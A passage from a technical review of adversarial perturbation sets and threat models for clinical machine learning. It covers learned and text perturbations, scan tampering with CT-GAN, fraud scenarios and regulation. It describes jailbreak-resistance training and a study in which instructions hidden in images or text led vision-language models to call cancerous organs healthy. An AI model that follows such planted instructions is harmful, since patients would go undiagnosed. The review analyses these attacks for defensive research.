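But it doesn't show that the set matches perception. The distance comes from a neural network, and Markus Kettunen and colleagues had shown in 2019 that small adversarial changes can produce a large LPIPS distance between nearly identical images. Proof is also difficult, because a verifier would need to bound the classifier over a region whose boundary depends on a second neural network. Even a successful proof would cover only the images that are close by the network's measure, which may leave out some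 that people consider similar.

### Sets learned from pairs of images

For many real changes, nobody can write down a formula, but examples exist. In 2020, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter learned a perturbation set from pairs of images, each with an original x and an altered version x′ of the same scene. One of their data sets shows rooms under different lighting.

They trained a generator g, a neural network that receives the original image and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered image. The list z encodes what changed, for example where the light comes from. The perturbation set contains everything that the generator can produce from small values of z:

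$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x) : \|z\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The formula still uses a norm ball, but the ball limits the list z instead of the pixels. The set can therefore include a new shadow across half the room while excluding faint random noise that no lamp would cause.

To test whether an image belongs to the set, we search the ball for a z that reproduces it. An exact match is unlikely, so the test has to allow some reconstruction error. The search for the worst case is ordinary PGD on z, since the gradient of the loss passes through the classifier and the generator. Wong and Kolter also obtained guarantees through randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to z. Each guarantee covers every z within some radius, and so every image that the generator makes from those values.

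The data do not fully determine the set, however, because someone still decides which pairs to collect and how large ε should be. If the generator was not trained on images of a flickering lamp, the proof does not cover flicker. If the generator blurs fine details, the classifier may learn to withstand blur as well as changes in lighting. Researchers can use held-out pairs to check how closely the generator reproduces real changes. The same method could work with pairs of scans of one patient from two machines.

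### Text and the meaning of a sentence

For text, the intended set is usually all sentences with the same meaning as the original, or at least those with the same correct answer. Adding a small number to a letter makes no sense, but language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. An attack can change those numbers slightly, so many training methods put a norm ball around the embeddings.

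Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, show how much the two sets can differ. They define the intended set as all sentences reachable by small, meaning-preserving edits, such as swapping two words or changing a letter, but their basic method trains on an ℓ∞ ball around the embeddings. They apply this method to LoRA and similar techniques, which adapt a large model by training only a few parameters.

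They chose a radius of 0.0001, partly because real edits seemed to cause small changes spread evenly over the embedding and partly because it worked best. With 1,000 training sentences from a dataset of bank customers' questions, accuracy was 72.86% at a radius of 0.0001, 63.03% at 0.001 and 4.41% at 0.01. The second reason is about how well the model trains, not which sentences have the same meaning.

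The ball excludes many simple typing errors. Deleting a letter from "card" gives "crd", which the tokenizer splits into "c" and "rd", so the altered sentence has more embeddings than the original. Adding numbers to the original embeddings doesn't change how many there are, so a larger radius would not bring this sentence into the ball.

To cover such errors, Cohen and colleagues add a finite set of all the sentences that one type of single-character edit can produce, such as deleting one letter. The algorithm uses the gradient to estimate which sentence raises the loss most and trains on that sentence. The table shows the accuracy of a model trained on 1,000 examples to classify how two words are related.

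| Training | No errors | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.81% | 60.67% | 56.82% | 68.51% |
| Random noise on embeddings | 89.08% | 61.19% | 57.22% | 69.42% |
| ℓ∞ ball around embeddings | 89.83% | 60.84% | 57.22% | 68.66% |
| Ball and single-character edits | 89.61% | 65.14% | 62.80% | 72.54% |

Training on the ball alone changed accuracy on misspelled words by less than half a point, no more than random noise did. Adding the edits raised that accuracy by 4 to 6 points, with almost no loss on correct spelling. The test uses the same types of misspelling as training, so the improvement shows robustness within the new set but not transfer to other errors. The model's accuracy on words with deleted or swapped letters is still 65% or less, far below its accuracy on correct text.

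The ball did seem to help with changes to whole words. On a small sample of the bank questions, it raised LoRA's accuracy by 17 to 19 points on questions with words replaced, deleted or swapped. But accuracy on unaltered questions rose by 23.6 points, so much of the benefit may come from better learning with little data rather than from robustness to the edits. When the same method adjusted all the model's parameters, the gains were 1.3 points on unaltered text and less than one point on altered text.

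The ball was less effective for models that write answers, and Cohen and colleagues used another set for them. They asked GPT-5.2, a large language model, to write variants of each training example that preserve the meaning and the expected answer. The training algorithm calculates the loss for every variant and uses the highest. With 200 training examples, this raised the share of exactly correct answers on a reading test from 47.28% to 52.20% when words in the questions were replaced by similar-sounding ones. The search finds the worst case among the listed variants, but the list covers only a tiny part of the intended set, and it may include variants outside that set if GPT-5.2 changed the meaning.

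When the set of allowed changes is finite, testing every member can give an exact proof of robustness. A developer who cares only about single deleted letters can test all 50 versions of a 50-letter sentence. But the number of versions grows quickly with more edits. If each word in a ten-word sentence can stay or be replaced by any of five synonyms, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions. In 2019, two groups, led by Robin Jia and Po-Sen Huang, used interval bounds to avoid testing each one. For each word, they computed a region of embeddings that contains all its permitted substitutes, then followed these regions through the network. A proof for these regions therefore covers every permitted sentence, though it must also cover many points that correspond to no word. The small ball used in training gives no such guarantee, because it may contain no sentence except the original.

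The same difference matters when developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. The model should refuse however the user phrases the request, so the intended set includes paraphrases, invented stories and added strings of odd characters. Searching for such prompts takes a lot of computation. In 2024, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues instead trained on small changes to the embeddings, kept within a norm ball, and their models also became much more resistant to attacks written as ordinary text.

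*MixAT*, a 2025 paper by Csaba Dékány and colleagues, found that earlier defences left much of the intended set uncovered. It counts a request as unsafe if at least one of several attacks gets the model to comply, which corresponds to testing on a union of sets. By this measure, those defences failed on more than 50% of requests. The paper's training method rewords a harmful request and then searches a ball around the embeddings of the new version. This reduced failures to under 20% and took about as much computation as training on embeddings alone. The improvement came from placing the balls around more of the sentences that an attacker might write.

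## Who could alter a clinical input, and by how much

Before choosing among these sets for a hospital, a developer needs to know who would want to change an input and how they could change it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) criticises most papers on defences for skipping this step and studying abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. Medical research has often done the same. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) names misdiagnosis and insurance fraud as dangers but mainly considers attacks inside an ℓ∞ ball, though neither danger obviously implies that limit.

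A clinical threat model should state the attacker's goal, knowledge and point of access, and also whether a clinician will look at the input before anyone acts on the output. The table lists the main points of access.

| Point of access | Example of a change | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or sensor | a mark on the skin, a misplaced electrode | the patient, anyone at the bedside |
| Acquisition | a patterned patch on the camera lens | clinic staff |
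| Stored image | new values for any of the pixels | staff with access, an intruder on the network |
| Record or billing code | a different code for the same illness | the hospital or doctor who bills |
| Text given to a model | an instruction hidden in a letter or an image | anyone whose documents reach the model |

The point of access affects how precisely an attacker can control the change. Someone who edits a stored file can set each pixel to an exact value, whereas a patch on a lens has to work on every photograph the camera takes. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* analyses attacks that corrupt training data, but S describes only changes to the inputs of a trained model.

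### Fraud when a model approves the payment

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) that medicine gives people unusually strong reasons to deceive a model. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and they cite an estimate that medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. Some providers already "upcode", choosing the diagnosis or procedure codes that pay the most. Insurers respond by demanding specific tests as proof of a diagnosis, and Finlayson and colleagues expect them to start demanding confirmation from an algorithm too.

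Their main example starts from the real case of a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Suppose an insurer tried to prevent this by running every skin photograph through a melanoma classifier before paying for surgery. A dishonest dermatologist could add adversarial noise to the photographs so that the classifier always recommended surgery. If he did this only for borderline lesions, on which specialists disagree anyway, a human reviewer would find it very hard to prove that anything was wrong.

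Submitting a photograph of somebody else's melanoma could be easier for an insurer to detect than adding adversarial noise to the patient's own image. Skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so the insurer could check whether a new image matches the patient's earlier ones or has already appeared in another claim. Adversarial noise leaves those personal features intact, so the altered image would pass both checks.

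Drug companies and insurers have similar motives. Regulators sometimes accept a change in tumour size on a scan as evidence that a cancer drug works, and the median revenue from such a drug can reach $1.67 billion within four years of approval. If a model measured the tumours, a company could alter the scans slightly in its own favour, even if it later had to publish them. An insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms a certain diagnosis could add noise to mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations.

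The argument also applies to billing codes and medical text, where the attacker needs no noise. A provider can pick codes that are each truthful but together trigger an unusually high payment. The group developed this point in a 2019 *Science* article. In their view, upcoding is arguably already an adversarial attack on insurers' rules.

Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers and fooled all three, so the technical part of their argument has some support. The rest depends on a forecast about how insurers and regulators will use models, and Finlayson and colleagues call their scenarios hypothetical. Three years later, Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021) still wrote in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* that algorithms may assist reimbursement decisions "in the near future". The Florida dermatologist did not need to fool a model to commit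 his fraud.

### Altered scans that also deceive the radiologist

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who wants to change the diagnosis. The motives they list include murder, insurance fraud, sabotaging research and forcing a political candidate to withdraw. They trained one neural network to fill a gap in a lung scan with cancerous tissue and another to fill it with healthy tissue. Their program cuts a small block out of a three-dimensional CT scan, replaces the contents to match the surroundings and puts the block back.

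Three radiologists and a prize-winning cancer detection model then read 80 scans. Nobody told the radiologists that 60 of the scans were fakes. The table counts readings by patient.

| Reader | Fake cancer read as cancer | Removed cancer missed |
|---|---|---|
| Three radiologists | 89 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Detection model | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

These counts come from the detailed results. The paper's summaries are slightly stronger. They give 94% or 95.8% success for removals and include the claim that the model misdiagnosed every altered scan, although it still found cancer in four. In a second trial with 20 other scans, the radiologists knew about the attack. Injection still succeeded 70% of the time and removal 90% in the results section, or 60% and 87% in the introduction. The exact rates are uncertain with so few scans, but warning the radiologists clearly did not solve the problem.

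The fakes had to be realistic to fool radiologists. When Mirsky and colleagues pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fakes, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The pasted tumours had visible edges, cut through airways or had the wrong noise pattern. *Jekyll* (2021) likewise proposes visible changes to medical images meant to mislead both the clinician and the model.

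A norm ball describes these changes badly. At the network's resolution, the edited block has 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 values, while a full scan can have more than 157 million, so the attack changes roughly 0.02% of them. But the changes inside the block are large. Healthy lung is mostly air and has a value of around −800 on the CT scale, while a solid tumour is close to water, at 0, so replacing one with the other changes a value by about 800 units. If the scale is 2,000 units wide, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows changes of only about 63 units.

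A larger radius would not help, because the changes alter what the image shows. As with the 3 that becomes an 8, adversarial training would teach the model a mistake, in this case to ignore tumours. Unlike with the digit, however, a correct reading of the altered image would be wrong about the patient's condition. The scanner has to protect the file instead. Mirsky and colleagues recommend a digital signature, a code that the scanner attaches to each scan and that no longer matches if anyone edits the scan. The standard file format for medical images already supported signatures in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital archive use them.

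### Who needs an imperceptible change?

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five categories by what they may submit and whether they must start from a given input. The table applies these categories to clinical examples.

| Category | What the attacker may submit | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input with changes nobody can detect | a scan that a reviewer will compare with the original |
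| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input with any change that keeps its content | a skin photograph that must still show the same patient |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks real | a CT scan with a convincing fake tumour |
| Content-constrained input | anything that carries a required content | a claim that must include a certain expensive procedure |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | an image that only a machine will process |

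The usual norm ball comes closest to the category of indistinguishable changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would be restricted to such changes and found no compelling example. In one of their other examples, people who illegally stream boxing matches past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers accept visible changes as long as they can follow the fight. An attacker often benefits from a less noticeable change, but can try a more obvious one if a subtle one fails.

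Finlayson's dermatologist can change the lighting, focus or framing of a photograph quite noticeably without arousing suspicion, even though an auditor may inspect it. The auditor sees only the submitted version, which has to look like an ordinary photograph of the right patient. The dermatologist can also take twenty photographs and submit the one that the model scores highest.

An observer can notice a small difference only with some record of the original. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that cameras and scanners store a hash of every image, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one pixel does. This check detects a change of 1/255 as easily as a change of 100/255, so an attacker gains nothing by making the change imperceptible. A norm ball fits better when the comparison has to tolerate small differences, for example because the hospital compresses its images before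 sending them. The check misses changes made before the camera computes the hash, such as when an eye doctor puts a patterned patch on the lens.

Whether a change is imperceptible matters most when a clinician reads the same image as the model and might overrule it. The change then has to fool the model without making the clinician suspicious, but a clinician who reads the image correctly may still notice that the model is wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that much depends on how a system presents its result and what the radiologist does with it. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it had approved an eye-disease algorithm that works without a clinician's interpretation. If nobody looks at the image, the attacker doesn't need to hide the change.

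### Closed systems and easier crimes

Some researchers doubt that attackers could get this far. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, say that adversarial attacks are generally not a major concern for clinical MRI because the systems are typically closed and require a password. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, consider it unrealistic that an attacker would have a specific hospital's model and data. Of the 16 studies they reviewed of attacks on chest X-ray models, only five tested an attacker with less than full knowledge.

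An attacker who can edit a stored image can often edit the written report too, which may be easier because it takes no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about stickers designed to stop a self-driving car from recognising a stop sign. A vandal could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

These objections are strong against an outsider who wants to add faint noise to a scan, but weaker against the attackers Finlayson and colleagues describe, who are doctors, companies and insurers with legitimate access to the images. These attackers also may not need the hospital's or insurer's own model. Most successful medical image classifiers at the time started from one of a few public networks, so an attacker could compute the noise on a similar model, which usually worked in Finlayson and colleagues' tests. The dermatologist would also learn from each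 claim whether the insurer's model had accepted his image, which is enough in principle for a decision-based attack. But such attacks can take thousands of attempts, and an insurer would probably notice that many nearly identical claims.

An attacker may do better to edit the scan than the report, because a radiologist may remember what she wrote and notice the change. If the attacker alters the scan before she reads it, she writes and signs the false report herself. This advantage applies to convincing fake tumours but not to noise that affects only a model.

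### Connected systems and hidden instructions

Hospital systems are also less closed than the password argument implies. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 image archive servers exposed to the internet. In a penetration test (a simulated break-in), they intercepted and altered CT scans on the network of a working hospital. The archive software's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice". Hospitals may have improved since 2019, but the test shows that a password on the scanner is not enough if the images then travel unencrypted.

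Outsiders can also attack models that accept both images and text by hiding an instruction in the material the model receives. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) studied this attack, called prompt injection, in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. The attacker needs no access to the model. A hospital may receive images on a disc from an outside radiology practice and then send them to an outside company that runs the model, and somebody could add an instruction at either stage. A malicious browser extension could also change the text a doctor submits.

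Clusmann and colleagues used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and photographs of skin. They asked four general-purpose models from 2024 to describe each image. Each attack added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placed in the text of the request, on the image itself or on the image before it. The table gives the share of lesions each model missed.

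| Model | No attack | With a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

All four models have since been superseded, and even without an attack they missed too many cancers to be trusted with a diagnosis. The sample of 18 patients is also small. The more lasting finding is that faint or tiny writing worked about as well as large, clear writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, while faint writing was much less effective on the two Claude models. Asking the models to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but it did not protect the others. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) have since studied the question in surgery, in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*.

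Faint writing on a scan may lie inside an ℓ∞ ball, but the same sentence in bold white letters in a black margin does not, even though it covers nothing of medical interest. An instruction in the accompanying text changes no pixels, so a pixel distance can't measure it. A radius doesn't describe where this attacker can add text or what instructions that text may contain, so the perturbation set has to specify both.

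### The record of real cases

None of these works documents anyone maliciously altering an input to deceive a clinical model in real care. Mirsky and colleagues broke in as a test, Clusmann and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, and the billing scenarios are hypothetical. Later papers often repeat the motives without adding a case. For example, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* takes its list of motives, which includes insurance fraud and favourable trial results, from an earlier article.

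The lack of known cases is a good reason not to treat these attacks as common, but it is weaker evidence that they never happen, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis or claim. In the first trial by Mirsky and colleagues, only one of the three radiologists reported anything unusual, some noise near one of the removed tumours. Without signatures or stored hashes, a hospital would have little chance of discovering such a change afterwards. Medical fraud and break-ins at hospitals are well documented, so the motives and some of the means exist.

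### What the rules require

Regulators expect manufacturers to consider deliberate attacks but let them choose the norm and radius. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure, plan how to handle vulnerabilities found after sale, and list the software components. FDA guidance also recommends a threat model for the whole system around the device. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices includes model evasion, meaning inputs crafted to cause a wrong answer, among the threats to address. FDA guidance is not legally binding. Under US law, software that only processes claims and bills is not a medical device, so these rules would not cover a model that checks billing codes.

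The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that must be assessed by an outside body. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must also take measures against adversarial examples and corrupted training data. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in October 2026. "Unauthorised third parties" describes an intruder on a hospital network better than a dermatologist who submits his own photographs, but the wording on adversarial examples is broad enough to include both.

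In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary taxonomy that provides common terms for attacks on machine learning. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Adding adversarial noise to a scan is evasion, corrupting training data is poisoning, and hiding an instruction in an outside document is indirect prompt injection. A developer can use these categories to describe an attacker, but still has to translate that description into a perturbation set.

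### Four attackers and their sets

For some attackers, the set of allowed changes is easy to define. Suppose a patient has six diagnoses and the medical record supports three codes for each. The hospital can then submit any of 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and an insurer can test its model on every one. For other attackers, the set has no simple boundary, or includes changes that no model should learn to ignore.

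| Attacker | What limits the change | Perturbation set | How to use the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist who wants an insurer's model to approve surgery | the photograph must match the patient and satisfy an auditor | all edits and retakes that still look like an ordinary photograph of the same lesion | train and test on noise, lighting, focus and framing; a small ℓ∞ ball covers only the noise |
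| Intruder who wants a false cancer diagnosis | the scan must look real to a radiologist | realistic replacements of small regions, with large changes inside them | do not train on it, because the correct reading changes; sign the scans and check the signatures |
| Hospital that wants a higher payment | the medical record must support every code | a finite list of permitted code combinations | test every combination, or search the list if it is too long |
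| Outsider who sends an image or letter to a multimodal model | the medical content must remain readable | any added instruction, in any wording and position | test many wordings and positions; no finite test covers them all |

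## What norm-bounded tests of clinical models have found

Most published tests of clinical models use a small ℓ∞ ball around a stored image. Their results are hard to compare because the same radius ε can allow quite different changes to a scan.

### A radius in clinical units

CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Software usually rescales a scan before it enters a neural network, and the radius ε applies to the rescaled values. If the software maps a range of W HU onto the interval from 0 to 1, a change of ε in the network's input corresponds to a change of εW HU in the scan.

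If a CT image spans 4,000 Hounsfield units (HU), a radius of 1/255 allows each pixel to change by about 16 HU. Radiologists often view soft tissue through a narrower window, for example 400 HU wide, which turns everything below it black and everything above it white. In that window, the same radius allows a change of 1.6 HU. A radius of 8/255 allows 125 HU over the full range and 12.5 HU in the narrower window.

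Some networks take inputs from −1 to 1 instead, and others take standardised inputs, which are divided by their standard deviation s. The table converts a radius of 0.004, or about 1/255, for each kind of input, with s assumed to be a quarter of the full range.

| Scale to which ε applies | Formula | Image spanning 4,000 HU | Window of 400 HU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | εW | 16 HU | 1.6 HU |
| −1 to 1 | εW/2 | 8 HU | 0.8 HU |
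| standardised | εsW | 4 HU | 0.4 HU |

The largest change in the table is 40 times the smallest. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), which studies images made from financial data, avoids this ambiguity by defining its radius on the raw 0-to-1 scale and converting it for models that take standardised inputs.

The meaning of a norm bound also depends on the stage at which the attacker intervenes. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (2024) limits the ℓ∞ size of changes to the scanner's measurements, from which a program reconstructs the image. Reconstruction combines many measurements into each pixel, so a radius of 0.01 in the measurements does not correspond to the same radius in the image.

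MRI has no fixed intensity scale like the Hounsfield scale, so a perturbation radius describes only a fraction of the brightness range. Dong and colleagues argue that attacks should be tailored to each type of scan because of such differences.

Ghamizi and colleagues tested chest X-ray models with radii that included 0.5/255, half of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. An attacker would need a finer image format or direct access to the network's input to make changes that small.

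### Cancer classifiers for three kinds of scan

Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2022), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, trained one network design to tell cancer from non-cancer on three kinds of scan, using 2,600 lung nodules from CT, 1,696 lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and a close variant of PGD, all of which used the network's gradients and kept the perturbation within an ℓ∞ ball.

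| | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Largest fall under attack, in points | 49.8 | 52.9 | 87.3 |
| Accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% |
| Errors without attack | 24.6% | 23.6% | 6.4% |
| Largest gain from adversarial training, in points | 42.9 | 35.7 | 73.2 |

The accuracy under PGD nearly equals the share of images each network already got wrong. We would expect this if the attack reversed nearly every answer, because reversing a wrong answer makes it right when there are only two classes. An attack does this when it treats the model's own answer as the correct label. An attacker who wanted only errors would leave the wrong answers alone, bringing accuracy close to zero. The networks were therefore probably even less robust than the published figures suggest.

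Joel and colleagues did adversarial training by filling half of each batch with PGD examples. The table shows the largest gains they found, and adversarial training helped less against larger changes. If the training radius was too large, the networks failed to learn and did badly on unaltered images as well.

Joel and colleagues also ran the attacks on networks for ordinary images. Most attacks on the medical networks succeeded at a radius below 0.004, while attacks on the CIFAR-10 network needed more than 0.01 and those on the MNIST network more than 0.07. They conclude that medical models are more vulnerable, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, a network that is right only 75% of the time on a two-class task probably has many images near its decision boundary, where a small change is enough to flip the prediction. Second, they standardised the medical images to unit variance.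 If the radius applied after this step, 0.004 would mean 0.4% of a standard deviation rather than 0.4% of the brightness range.

Later work repeats the figures without these qualifications. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites the three accuracies at 0.004 as a sign that models rely heavily on fine patterns clinicians cannot see. The accuracies show how easily the networks' answers change, but not which patterns the networks use.

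Measuring how easily a model's answer can be changed may be useful even without an attacker. When Joel and colleagues removed the fifth of the test images on which the model's answer was easiest to change, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.9 percentage points for CT, 3.7 for mammograms and 5.2 for MRI. A hospital could send such images to a radiologist instead of relying on the model.

Software can also detect many changes that people cannot see. Joel, Avesta and colleagues trained a network to recognise attacked images in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*. At a PGD radius of 0.004, the network's detection accuracy was 100% for CT and mammograms and 90% for MRI. These figures may not hold against an adaptive attack, which also targets the detector.

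### Chest X-rays and a failed search

Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. Each used a single data set, nine tested a single network design, and nine reduced the task to two classes. Only two considered strong defences. Most papers used attacks that can be strong, such as PGD, but ran them with few steps and a small radius.

Their own experiments used seven networks, each of which scores 18 possible findings. Six of the networks have the same design but different training data. Because one X-ray can show several diseases, Ghamizi and colleagues measured how far the k most probable labels agree:

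$$\text{acc}_k=\frac{\text{number of labels in both the true top } k \text{ and the predicted top } k}{k}$$

Top-1 accuracy checks only the most probable label. Top-3 accuracy gives partial credit, but it is flawed for X-rays with only one annotated disease, because labels tied at zero fill the other two places in the "true" top three.

The table shows the six networks' accuracy on 5,120 images from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, under a 25-step PGD attack with a radius of 1/255. The middle column gives each network's lowest accuracy when the attacker computed the changes on one of the other five networks.

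| Training data | Top-1, attack on the network itself | Top-1, best attack from another network | Top-3, attack on the network itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.78% | 15.66% | 21.41% |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 1.31% | 6.28% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 9.00% | 34.94% |
| MIMIC | 8.16% | 8.00% | 27.94% |
| RSNA | 8.09% | 7.09% | 21.16% |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest | 4.78% | 2.25% | 32.12% |

The networks' ranking under attack depends on both the measure and the test images. The NIH network had the highest top-1 accuracy, but the PadChest network had the highest top-3 accuracy. The NIH network's top-1 accuracy was 34.38% on CheXpert images and 3.31% on PadChest images, so a developer who tested on only one collection could reach the wrong conclusion about another. Ghamizi and colleagues don't report top-1 accuracy without an attack, so we can't tell how much of each difference existed before the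 attack.

Four of the six networks made more errors when the changes were computed on another network than when they were computed on the network itself, which suggests that PGD had missed errors. For the network trained on three collections, PGD missed at least half of the remaining errors.

Accuracy at different radii is further evidence that the search failed. As the radius grew from 0.5/255 to 4/255, top-3 accuracy fell from 34.56% to 13%, as expected, but top-1 accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because the attacker could reuse the changes found at the smallest radius and keep top-1 accuracy at 3.84% or less.

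Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that 25 steps may be too few to search the larger ball. Alternatively, the attack may have raised the total loss over all 18 findings, which can increase while the correct label stays in first place. Running PGD on the top label alone, with more steps and restarts, would help separate the two explanations.

The attack then targeted clinically implausible answers. In the NIH data, for example, infiltration often occurs with atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) but rarely with pneumothorax (air around the lung). Pushing the NIH network towards findings that seldom accompany its original answer reduced its top-1 accuracy from 13.78% to 2.69%.

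The ordinary attack counts any error as a success, including an implausible answer. If both attacks used the same radius, the ordinary attack could have made the changes that reduced accuracy to 2.69%, but it failed to find them. In that case, 13.78% was a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, and the gap between the two figures is not evidence that the network is especially weak against implausible answers.

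Distinguishing between errors still makes sense because some lead to worse treatment than others. But how rarely two findings occur together is only a rough guide to harm, because a doctor may notice an implausible diagnosis but not question a plausible one that is wrong.

Ghamizi and colleagues also say that their results refute earlier reports that PGD succeeded on 100% of chest X-rays. Since their search missed errors, the accuracy that remained after it is weak evidence against those reports.

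### Adversarial training and what radiologists find useful

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021), Han, Nebelung and colleagues tried to avoid the loss of ordinary accuracy that adversarial training often causes. They trained networks on 191,027 chest X-rays and on smaller sets of knee MRI slices and lung CT patches. They generated the perturbations with ten-step PGD in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1. For CT, that radius would be 20 HU if the scale covered 4,000 HU, and 2 HU if it covered 400.

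Their method changes batch normalisation, a common kind of network layer that rescales internal features using the average and spread of a batch. Altered images have different feature statistics from originals, so Han and colleagues gave each kind its own normalisation layers, with parameters γ for the originals and γ′ for the altered images. All other parameters, θ, are common to both:

$$\min_{\theta,\gamma,\gamma'}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L(\theta,\gamma;x,y)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\gamma';x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

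Han and colleagues compared the networks by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Adversarial training with a single set of normalisation layers clearly lowered AUC on the smaller data sets, and lowered it less on the large chest X-ray set. With separate normalisation layers, they found no significant difference from ordinary training.

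The test was not very sensitive, because the main chest X-ray test set had only 202 images and Han and colleagues called a difference significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. They also tested the networks on 22,433 X-rays from another institution. The network with separate layers came close to the ordinary one but was slightly worse for some conditions, including an enlarged heart. For pneumonia, which appears in only 2.4% of the main collection, adversarial training gave less accurate and less stable results.

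A more serious problem is that Han and colleagues do not show that one fixed setting provides both accuracy and robustness, because the accuracy comes from one set of normalisation layers and the robustness from the other. A hospital does not know in advance which images someone has altered. If it always uses the layers for originals, it keeps the accuracy but has no evidence of the same robustness, and if it always uses those for altered images, it may lose the accuracy.

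Six radiologists then rated saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the loss, for 100 images of each type. The scale ran from 0 (no connection with the disease) to 5 (a clear and unambiguous connection).

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial, one set of layers | Adversarial, separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
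| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Part of the explanation is that training against an ℓ∞ ball penalises the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, which tends to leave fewer pixels highlighted. Training on random noise alone did not have the same effect. When one radiologist rated maps for another 100 chest X-rays, those from networks trained on noise scored 1.14 and 1.35, while those from an adversarially trained network scored 2.14.

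This benefit does not depend on anyone attacking the model. However, even the best average rating is below 3, which means a "definite partial correlation". The radiologists also did not use the maps to make diagnoses, and Han and colleagues leave open whether the maps would improve accuracy.

### A model observer for CT doses

A model observer is a program that stands in for human readers when a hospital compares scanner settings. It helps find the lowest radiation dose at which an object is still visible. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a model observer that outputs a confidence score from 0 to 3 that an image contains a test object, and marks where the object is. They used 30,000 images of a phantom, a plastic block with small cylinders inside.

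FGSM changed the confidence score in up to 75% of images at radii between about 0.002 and 0.05. It changed the location less often, in about 25% of images for small perturbations and 42% for moderate ones. These percentages include every image where the model's answer changed, whether or not the original answer was right.

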